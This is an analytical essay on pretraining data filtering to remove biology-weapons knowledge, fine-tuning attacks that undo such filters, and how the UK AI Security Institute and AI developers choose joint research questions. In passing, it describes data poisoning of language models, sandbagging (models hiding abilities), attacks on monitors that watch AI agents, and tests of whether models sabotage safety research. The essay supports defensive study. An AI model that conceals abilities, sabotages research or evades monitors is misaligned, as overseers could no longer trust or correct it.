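Developers mostly deal with dangerous knowledge after pretraining, for example by fine-tuning a model to refuse certain questions. This does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can fine-tune the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write that attackers can undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. The researchers asked whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to retrain.

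The team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that borders on knowledge useful for biological weapons, and 24,453 scientific papers that the test's makers had collected on the same topics. This material is harmless enough to publish, and the researchers used it instead of real weapons information, as a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

Their filter has two stages, a blocklist and a classifier. To make the blocklist, the team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from the papers. They kept 6,178 terms for which these papers supplied at least 40% of the occurrences in a labelled collection of biology papers. A program then searches every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data, and these made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents. Searching for words takes little compute,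 so the team could screen more than 400 million documents this way.

Documents with two or more terms went on to the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to belong to the unwanted subject, and the team removed any that scored above 0.0105. They chose such a low threshold because they would rather lose harmless text than miss unwanted text.

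However, the team made little use of the classifier for the two main filtered models. The strong filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of higher-quality text. The weak filter was identical during pretraining, but in the final stage it removed only the documents that the classifier also flagged, or 4.96%. The team also tried using both the blocklist and the classifier throughout, which gave similar results and needed less than 1% of the compute used for training.

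The blocklist removed far more than its target. On the team's broader test set, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. It must have been even less precise on the real data, because proxy documents made up over a third of the test set, a much higher share than in ordinary web text. Without the classifier, the blocklist removed 8 to 9% of the dataset, and most of that was probably harmless. Oxford's announcement mistakenly gives 8 to 9% as the share removed by the two-stage pipeline, and describes it as only the relevant material.

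### What the filtered models had learned

The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in a final stage. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice to reach the same total of 550 billion tokens. The researchers chose this amount because it was enough for the unfiltered model to answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

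Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore used two versions that are harder to game. One has 868 multiple-choice questions, without those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and shows the model each answer separately, and the researchers check which one the model rates as most probable.

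| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU, a general exam | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on the multiple-choice version they were still nine or ten points above it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, reports that the best filters cut WMDP-Bio scores to near-random chance, which is accurate only when answers are scored separately. The gap between the strong and weak filters is small enough to be noise, since the sampling error on 868 questions is about 1.6 points for each score. The filtered models lost little general ability. EleutherAI's researchers were surprised that removing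 almost a tenth of the training documents had so little effect, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

### Retraining the filtered models

To test whether the safeguard would last, the team attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers. They went through the whole set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The attack was strong because some of the test questions came from these same papers. Each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 9,300 steps, though the paper describes this as up to 10,000. The team ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones.

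Scores rose for every model, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one to the end. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with circuit breaking scored as high as the unfiltered model after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. They also lost their protection after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not have this effect on the filtered models. The team concludes that filtering withstands more than ten times as much tampering as the best post-training methods.

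That is a relative claim. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the pretraining text, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. In the version for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) concede that this is not much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They argue that the attacker's real difficulty would be getting good data, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm done by fine-tuning on it.

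Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, later estimated that one such run cost about $50 and wrote that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The compute estimate is reasonable, and they acknowledge that it assumes the attacker already has suitable data. However, the $50 run recovered only part of the lost performance. Full recovery would cost more, but O'Brien and colleagues did not continue the run long enough to show how much.

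### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it. This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and put what they find into the prompt.

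Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering protected the models against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But when the team fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could even make use of filtering's weakness by leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and giving trusted users a database that supplies it.

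To go further than filtering, the team also trained models on false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final training stage. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove.

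### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, was posted on an Anthropic research blog on 19 August 2025. It covered the wider subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six ways of detecting text about these weapons. The method that used the least compute counted the names of dangerous items on a list. The one that used the most gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about harmful content and asked it to flag violations. Another used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples.

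To compare the methods, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless documents and measured how well each method told them apart. They left out the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some of the harmful text. They used the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the method flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small model for that.

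They also tried using a rule-following prompt to check what the small model flagged. Although the prompted method had scored best in the comparison, this combination produced a model that did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers think their artificial test documents differed too much from real web text. The same problem could affect other classifier scores, including those for the AISI study's blocklist, which also come largely from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. In the end, Anthropic's team used the small model alone.

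They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents, because the team drew the filtered set from a larger pool. They tested harmful knowledge with WMDP questions and measured the result against chance:

score = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%).

Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 percentage points better than guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. The score is therefore 5.8 / 8.7, or about 0.67, which matches the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. Anthropic gives an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

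At the same setting, the team found no significant loss in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology questions unrelated to weapons. The mathematics results were noisy across the filter thresholds they tried, better at some and worse at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology.

Anthropic calls the model medium-sized but does not give its number of parameters or the share of documents removed. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment or work out how much text the company removed to get its 33% result.

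### The two studies side by side

| | EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does filtering survive retraining? | Can a filter cut dangerous knowledge and spare useful abilities? |
| Threat | People who download and retrain a model | Misuse of the company's own models |
| Subject removed | Biology close to weapons research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
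| Scale | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | "Medium" |
| Documents removed | 8.42% in pretraining | Not stated |
| Test accuracy | 43.0% to 34.0–35.4% (multiple choice) | 33.7% to 30.8% |
| Cut relative to chance | 42–50% | 33% |
| Retraining | 305 million tokens | Not tested |
| Information in the prompt | Tested, and the filter did not help | Not tested |

The row for the cut relative to chance uses Anthropic's formula for both studies. O'Brien and colleagues do not report this figure, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. On this measure the two filters look fairly similar, although raw accuracy fell about three times as much in the AISI study. When the AISI team scored answers separately, the cut was 84% with the weak filter and complete with the strong one.

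The comparison is still rough because the tests differ. The AISI team dropped questions that a model can answer without knowing any biology, and Anthropic reports no such step. If Anthropic's model earned some of its 8.7 points above chance through guessing tricks, filtering could not have removed those points, and the true loss of knowledge was larger than 33%. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored well below the 50% that the 6.9-billion-parameter model reached on the standard biology test. Anthropic's model may have been smaller, or its questions may have been harder.

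The two studies address different threats, which explains most of their other differences. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen what users type and what the model answers, and can refuse to let strangers fine-tune the model, so filtering the training data is one of several safeguards. A developer that publishes the parameters loses these other controls, which is why the AISI team spent so much of its effort on attacks.

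### What a joint paper could have added

Chen and colleagues named robustness to fine-tuning as the obvious next step and cited the AISI study as concurrent work. AISI's researchers already had attacks they could have run on Anthropic's models, so a joint paper could have shown whether the 33% reduction would survive 305 million tokens of retraining. It could also have tested filters on larger models, which O'Brien and colleagues wanted to do but lacked the compute for.

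Working with Anthropic would probably have made the study less open. The AISI team published its models and code, so others could check the results and run their own attacks. EleutherAI attributes the lack of earlier public research to companies keeping pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright lawsuits. Both concerns would have applied to a paper on Anthropic's own models and data. One solution may be to train models specially for the experiment, as the researchers did in the later poisoning study, and publish their sizes and the amount of training text. But such models are no closer to a commercial one than those the AISI team trained without Anthropic.

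Two teams using different filters, data and models independently found that filtering lowers scores on dangerous subjects with little loss of general ability. These two results are better evidence than the single result a joint paper would have produced.

### Filtering at larger scale

Several groups studied the question of scale in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, another harmless stand-in. Rathi was at Anthropic and Stanford, and neither author was at AISI. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less damage to related subjects such as biology. An unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as badly as their largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to do as badly as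 the largest document-filtered one. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

Other researchers have found the same trend. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens on the removed subjects and stays small on everything else. Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes AISI staff but nobody from a frontier developer, removed viral proteins from the data used to train protein sequence models, which became worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. This loss was greater in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, although much of it was concentrated in a single virus family.

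Larger filtered models are not necessarily harder to retrain. In the protein study, retraining the largest model on the missing sequences fully restored its performance for $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, as did the share of the original training that an attacker has to match, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as language models grew. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, found that larger models were no harder to retrain when document filtering was used alone. A model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, and one with about a billion needed 100,000, even though the larger one had trained on nine times as much text.

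Glarou and Jaggi propose combining filtering with a second method. While pretraining on filtered data, they regularly used some of the removed documents for one training step that made medical text less probable. With this addition, the billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only about 0.01% of its pretraining text. When they continued the attack, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

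Two other papers describe ways to concentrate a model's knowledge of a subject in a separate part of the model, which the developer can then remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on a model trained on Wikipedia. The method achieved a better balance than filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge, and labelling errors affected it less. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a similar design that lets one training run produce several versions of a model, some with knowledge of a sensitive subject and some without. A company could use this to give trusted users access to more knowledge than the public gets.

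### Filtering in practice and O'Brien's second thoughts

*Position* (2026), a paper about how governments and companies could misuse safety techniques, warns that data filtering can also remove politically unwelcome information, and cites press reports that Chinese companies already filter training data for this purpose. It adds that someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can influence models trained on it without their developers knowing. A more accurate classifier would not answer this objection, because it is about who controls the filter.

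In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of around 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as large as the models in the AISI study. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the later reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

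In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in the AISI study, wrote that the paper had presented filtering too favourably. He said he and his co-authors had concentrated on what filtering could do, when they should have stressed that it is not enough for a model that anyone can download. He worried that companies now treated it as a robust solution, and he thought Moonshot's results looked weak. He urged open-weight developers to invest in safeguards that survive retraining.

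He had also changed his mind about information in the prompt. In 2025 he thought an attacker would gain little from a model that had to be given the dangerous documents, because the attacker could read them himself. The original paper makes this point in a footnote. By late 2026 AI agents were running his experiments around the clock, and he thought a capable model with the right documents could be far more useful than the documents alone.

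O'Brien is a little hard on the paper, since its abstract already mentions the problem with prompts and the team tested the combined attack that defeated every defence. But he is right that the balance has shifted. The AISI team measured whether a small model could answer multiple-choice questions when given an abstract, which is little evidence of what a much more capable agent could do with a whole library.

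## Who chooses the research questions

In 2025, AISI and Anthropic both studied data filtering and data poisoning. They wrote a joint paper on poisoning but published separately on filtering, so a shared interest in a subject is not enough to produce a joint paper. They also have to find a question that both are willing to answer publicly.

Agenda-setting means influence over which questions researchers study. It involves at least four acts, which different people may perform: proposing a question, agreeing or declining to have one's staff work on it, paying for the work, and ruling a question out, often long before anyone proposes it, by writing a remit that does not cover it. A company could strongly influence a government body's research without proposing anything, by agreeing only to the questions it liked.

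### Where the questions came from

The poisoning study has the clearest origin. In their contribution statement, Souly and colleagues credit Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI with the experiments that led to the core hypothesis, that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Davies also supported the direction of the research throughout and led the project with Robert Kirk, also of AISI. The idea therefore came from the public side, but Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the study's largest test, the main pretraining experiment, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues.

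The statement does not describe the early experiments or identify which organisation approached the other. The Anthropic authors were also familiar with the subject. Nicholas Carlini's work on manipulating Wikipedia dates from 2023, and Rando co-wrote a paper that year on planting backdoors through the human feedback used to train models. They may well have had similar ideas, even if the hypothesis was not theirs.

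The debate paper's question came from the companies. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, when he was at OpenAI. AISI traces the difficulty that the joint paper addresses, the hidden flaw, to the 2023 paper from Google DeepMind. By May 2025 Irving was AISI's chief scientist, and the institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed the same difficulty among its objectives. The joint paper appeared a month later. No company had to persuade AISI to take up the question, because one of the people who had worked on it longest had joined the institute.

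It is harder to tell who chose the question behind *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Its correspondence addresses belong to AISI and to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, so people outside the big companies probably coordinated it. But Shah and Farquhar say their Google DeepMind team also developed and tested its central argument. The argument is that a model's written reasoning is often a poor guide to how it reached its answer on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the model needs to write out its reasoning to get the answer at all, so monitoring that reasoning can be informative. They believe their team's work moved the field towards this view and helped bring about a tentative industry consensus that written reasoning is worth preserving. If they are right, a developer persuaded other researchers to change which questions they thought worth asking.

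AISI probably proposed the sandbagging study. It announced the paper as its own and had already said in its agenda that it was particularly concerned about sandbagging, because a model that conceals a dangerous ability could delay safeguards against that ability. Either AISI or Google DeepMind could have suggested the control monitoring paper. AISI's control team concentrates on AI agents that developers use inside their own systems, and Google DeepMind has to monitor such agents.

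### The areas in the Google DeepMind agreement

Organisations can also agree on research subjects before they plan a particular paper. AISI and Google DeepMind did this in the research MoU they announced on 11 December 2025, but their published accounts of it differ. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial areas, while Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three.

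| Subject | AISI's description | Google DeepMind's description |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Monitoring chains of thought for alignment, expanding on the earlier collaboration | Techniques for monitoring a system's "thinking", or chain of thought |
| The economy | AI's impact on economic activity, to inform long-term understanding of the labour market | Simulated real-world tasks, which experts score and validate, to help predict effects such as long-term labour market impact |
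| Social and emotional effects | Not listed | Socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that do not align with human wellbeing |

The omission of the third area is probably just editorial, because AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), named all three eleven days later in *Our 2025 year in review*. Neither announcement says which side suggested which area.

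By late October 2026, more than ten months after the agreement, the AI Security Institute's blog had not named Google DeepMind as a partner on any work in these areas. The control monitoring paper is close to the first area, but it appeared in the same month as the agreement, so the research must have begun earlier. The blog rarely names co-authors, so one of its posts could describe a joint paper.

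Both organisations also published related work separately. On monitoring, AISI released a report in May 2026 on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Shah and Farquhar describe several Google DeepMind studies of written reasoning, including a measure of how much new model designs still need it, but mention AISI only in connection with control monitoring. On the economy, AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common workplace tasks. The study was published in February 2026, less than two months after the agreement, so it is unlikely to have resulted from the agreement. On social and emotional effects, the closest posts are an April 2026 post on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a June post on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Google DeepMind's work on the economy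 and on social and emotional effects could easily be missing from the comparison, because Shah and Farquhar cover only one of its teams.

The subjects in the MoU were already on AISI's May 2025 agenda, which included when chain-of-thought monitoring may fail, threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market, and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. The emphasis did change somewhat. The agenda presents the labour market as a possible source of instability, while the two announcements use the more neutral word "impact". Isaac and Larter add that the work on social and emotional effects will build on existing Google DeepMind research, which they say helped define the area. This may just be polite wording for a partnership announcement, but whoever defines a problem also affects what counts as an answer to it. The eventual papers will show whose definition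 the researchers used.

### Paying for questions and ruling them out

Each organisation presumably paid its own staff to work on the joint papers. Souly and colleagues acknowledge government support for the poisoning study. Company money enters more directly through AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the programme's backers, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders.

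The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets the programme's priorities. Its *Our priority research areas* asks for projects on either preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them. Applicants otherwise have a lot of freedom, and AISI suggests looking for ideas in the lists of open problems kept by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. AISI also acknowledges that many of its own questions concern debate and similar ways of supervising AI, and says it wants to cover other areas in as much detail. An academic could therefore take a question from Anthropic's list and receive a grant from a fund that Anthropic supports, although AISI runs the competition. This is not improper, since Anthropic's researchers probably know as well as anyone which problems are open, but it means a developer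 can influence what people propose as well as which proposals succeed.

AISI rules out research questions mainly through how it defines its purpose. It says it prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver. The last criterion gives it a reason to avoid work that companies already do well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the institute's change of name from safety to security removed civil society's concerns from its scope. This overstates the effect on its research, because three months after the change AISI listed work on overreliance on AI, the labour market and manipulation, the first two as part of a programme that was new that year. The paper's argument is stronger if it means that outside groups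 have little say in what AISI studies. AISI says it takes account of input from governments and society when it revises its list of risks, but it does not explain how.

Developers can also rule out research questions less visibly, by declining suggestions. As with access to models, nobody has to report this, and people may not even think of it as a refusal if a suggestion gets no reply.

### AISI's agenda and the joint papers compared

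AISI divides its published agenda into eleven areas, four of which have a joint paper. The examples in the last column are mostly from AISI's blog.

| Area in the May 2025 agenda | Joint paper | Example of AISI's other work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | None | Tests of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview |
| Dual-use science | None | Data filtering in protein models |
| Criminal misuse | None | A method for measuring AI assistance with fraud |
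| Autonomous systems | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*; *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Tests of whether models can copy themselves |
| Societal resilience | None | The workplace productivity pilot |
| Human influence | None | The persuasion experiments published in *Science* |
| Science of evaluations | None | Statistical tools for analysing test results |
| Capabilities post-training | None | A protocol for bringing out a model's full ability in tests |
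| Safeguard analysis | The poisoning study | An automated attack on safeguards |
| Control | *Practical Challenges of Control Monitoring* | ControlArena, a software library for control experiments |
| Alignment | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | The Alignment Project |

Some of these assignments are debatable, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* could just as well go under control. The areas with a joint paper also include many topics without one. For example, AISI's list of safeguard analysis topics includes data filtering, the misuse of open-weight models and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI agent will read), but none of these has led to a paper with a frontier developer.

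All five joint papers concern the technical problem of keeping a model honest, supervised or free of tampering. None is about how people might use a working model or be affected by it. Developers may be reluctant to work on those subjects, but that would not explain every gap. Companies have an obvious interest in studying cyber misuse, and AISI regularly tests their models for it, but the results appear in AISI's own reports rather than in joint papers. Joint papers may yet appear in two of the missing areas, since Google DeepMind has agreed to study economic and emotional effects, and AISI's May 2026 partnership with Microsoft also covers societal resilience.

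The published agenda is also incomplete. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives, and it gives no details for dual-use science, which includes biological and chemical risks.

### Whether joint work bends the agenda

One can reasonably argue that writing papers with developers pulls a public research body away from the questions it most needs to ask.

1. A joint paper needs the developer's consent.
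2. Developers consent more readily to questions whose answers cost them little.
3. AISI's staff time is limited.
4. Joint work therefore draws AISI's effort away from questions that developers dislike.

A joint paper needs the developer's consent almost by definition, but an employee's agreement may not amount to the company's. Samuel Marks was the only Anthropic author of the sandbagging paper, and one scientist joining a project AISI was already running is quite different from a company deciding what AISI may study. AISI also has to consent. It can turn down a company's suggestion, so a developer that wants a government body's name on a paper has to offer something AISI thinks is worth doing.

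The argument depends on the claim that developers avoid research whose results could hurt their interests, and the poisoning study looks like a counterexample. Every developer that trains on public web text would prefer poisoning to be impractical, but Anthropic helped show that it might be easier than people thought and then publicised the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a milder case. It calls for keeping reasoning readable, which could limit how developers train future models, and 23 of the developers' employees signed it.

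However, a result can be unwelcome without doing a developer much harm. The poisoning study's findings apply equally to all developers, so no competitor gains from them. The team did not test whether Claude had been poisoned. The only closed commercial model in the study was GPT-3.5-turbo, and no one from its developer, OpenAI, co-authored the paper. None of the five joint papers sets out to find a fault in a product that a co-author's employer sells. This is to be expected if the argument is correct, but it also has an innocent explanation. A critical study of Claude would be less credible with Anthropic staff among its authors, so AISI has good reason to write such studies alone even if Anthropic were willing to take part.

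Companies will evidently agree to some research that is more probing than the joint papers, at least when AISI does the writing. In July 2026 AISI described its early findings from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI agents. The work required the companies' cooperation, and the results might embarrass them.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and is growing, so it may not be very short of staff time. The five joint papers together have at most 26 places for AISI authors, and Irving fills three of them. Joint work can also save AISI effort. Anthropic's staff designed and ran the largest part of the poisoning study, which AISI would otherwise have had to do itself or go without. But a headcount doesn't reflect differences in how valuable people's time is, and the chief scientist's attention is presumably the scarcest.

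Even if all this were true, the conclusion would need evidence that AISI neglected something. Three of the poisoning paper's four AISI authors, Alexandra Souly, Kirk and Davies, continued to examine Anthropic in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which had no company co-author and tested whether frontier models, including two of Anthropic's, would sabotage safety research. Shared interest also isn't necessarily evidence of influence. AISI and Anthropic would both want to know how many documents it takes to poison a model even if they had never spoken, and the two separate filtering studies show that they sometimes arrive at the same question independently.

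The argument therefore explains which questions end up in joint papers better than it explains what AISI studies as a whole. The more plausible influence on AISI's research as a whole, which the argument leaves out, is that AISI and the developers draw on the same people. Irving brought debate from industry, and AISI deliberately hires people from the leading companies for their expertise. Its team on autonomous systems also learns what safeguards to expect through regular discussions with developers. This influence doesn't require a company to refuse anything. A researcher who has spent years at a developer may sincerely think that its problems are the important ones, and often they are. The shared interest that counts against the argument could therefore be partly the result of earlier influence.

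### Why published papers cannot settle it

Published papers show only the proposals that succeeded. Suppose that a fraction s of the questions AISI proposes would be costly for a developer to have answered, and that the developer agrees to a costly question with probability a and to a cheap one with probability b. If every agreed project leads to a paper, the share of joint papers on costly questions will be about

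sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

If half of AISI's proposals are costly and the developer agrees to 20% of those and 80% of the others, a fifth of the joint papers will be on costly questions. The share would also be a fifth if only 20% of AISI's proposals were costly and the developer agreed to everything. The developer filters the agenda heavily in the first case and has no effect on it in the second, but a reader who sees only the papers cannot tell which happened. With only five papers, even the share is hard to estimate.

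The formula understates the problem because its three quantities affect one another. AISI's staff may stop proposing questions they expect a company to decline. That would lower s and raise the rate of agreement, so a company with a great deal of influence could truthfully say that it almost never refuses. Projects that both sides begin and later abandon are also invisible, as are those that a company agrees to only after AISI has changed the question.

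Readers could judge much better who chooses the research questions if AISI listed the joint projects it had suggested and what became of each, perhaps after a delay and without naming the company. The list would still leave out questions that nobody raised.

### What medicine has measured

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in medicine and public health. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases for studies published up to September 2017 on how company sponsorship affects the choice of research topics in any field, and found 36. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes or activities that it can sell. Seven analysed companies' internal documents and described how industries promoted research topics that supported their policy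 and legal positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship might affect their priorities.

The internal documents came from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, according to *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) from the University of Sydney, where the team worked. The companies spread their preferred topics partly through conferences, committees and other joint initiatives with people outside the industry. This finding is the most relevant to AISI, because an institution can adopt a company's priorities that way without receiving any of its money.

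The best-known figures come from research on food. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the industry-sponsored projects in one study concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, while 10% concerned highly processed food. These figures have a narrow basis. According to the University of Sydney, only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by the chocolate maker Mars gave enough detail about their projects to analyse. The same paper describes a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest without testing whether a competitor's drug works better.

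The evidence is less consistent on whether industry ties change what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found a shift towards private needs and others that found no significant shift. It criticises both groups for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies, because researchers may not notice what has influenced them. It also argues that studying only direct ties misses the effect on academics who have none. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* reviews opinion among alcohol researchers, many of whom believe that industry funding distorts the choice of topics. It acknowledges a similar weakness, since it reports researchers' beliefs and does not measure the effect itself.

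The medical findings make it reasonable to expect that developers will prefer some questions to others, and that this preference will affect joint work even when the results are accurate. They give much weaker support to the claim that joint work displaces other research, because comparing topics at one point in time shows what companies fund but not what the same scientists would otherwise have done. Most of these studies also involve a company funding academics who need the money, whereas the government pays AISI's researchers. AISI needs developers' cooperation, which could give developers similar leverage, but the medical studies did not measure that.

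Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the 2018 review, recommended that researchers disclose both who paid and what part industry played in choosing the questions. This would take a sentence or two in a joint paper. Souly and colleagues came close to such a disclosure when they named, in their contribution statement, the two people whose experiments led to the hypothesis. A reader can learn more about agenda-setting from that line than from the author list.

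## Who gets the credit

The poisoning paper has thirteen authors. An author list like this one gives credit for the work, shows who is responsible for its correctness, and can suggest that the authors' employers endorse it. In a joint paper, credit, responsibility and endorsement may not all belong to the same people or institutions. Javier Rando of Anthropic ran the main experiment, for example, but the contact addresses on the paper belong to a British government department, so a reader who found a mistake in that experiment would write to officials who did not run it. The reader might also assume that the government endorses the findings, although civil servants can publish research without ministers taking a view on it.

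### Two standards for dividing credit

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) drew up the best-known definition of an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria:

1. contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
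3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

An author has to meet all four ICMJE criteria. Other contributors belong in the acknowledgements, including people who only raised money, provided general supervision of the research group or edited the text. Under the fourth criterion, anyone who accepts credit must also answer for the work. ICMJE also expects each author to know which colleague is responsible for which part. It does not specify how much work counts as a substantial contribution. If authors can't agree on who should be listed, ICMJE refers the dispute to the institutions where the work took place. For a joint paper, these would include a company and a government body, which might disagree.

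The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) describes the work in more detail, using a list of 14 roles that the American standards body NISO approved as a standard in 2022. According to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, its developers meant it to complement traditional authorship. NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) defines conceptualization as forming the research goals, investigation as performing the experiments, validation as checking that the results can be reproduced, and resources as supplying materials, including computing. A CRediT statement shows who did what, but not whether that was enough to make someone an author or who answers for errors.

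Researchers who post a machine-learning preprint don't have to follow either standard. The poisoning team wrote its own one-paragraph contribution statement, which identifies people by their initials.

### Who did what in the poisoning study

Four of the 13 authors are affiliated with AISI, three with Anthropic and six with the Alan Turing Institute. Some also hold university posts, including Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, who belong to a research group at Oxford. The table's third column follows the contribution statement, and the fourth is an approximate translation into CRediT roles, which the team did not use.

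| Author | Affiliation | Contribution | Closest CRediT roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra Souly | AISI | Core contributor; designed and ran most of the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments | Methodology, investigation |
| Javier Rando | Anthropic | Core contributor; designed and ran the main pretraining experiment; large share of the writing | Methodology, investigation, writing |
| Ed Chapman | Alan Turing Institute | Core contributor; with Davies, ran the early experiments behind the hypothesis | Conceptualization, investigation |
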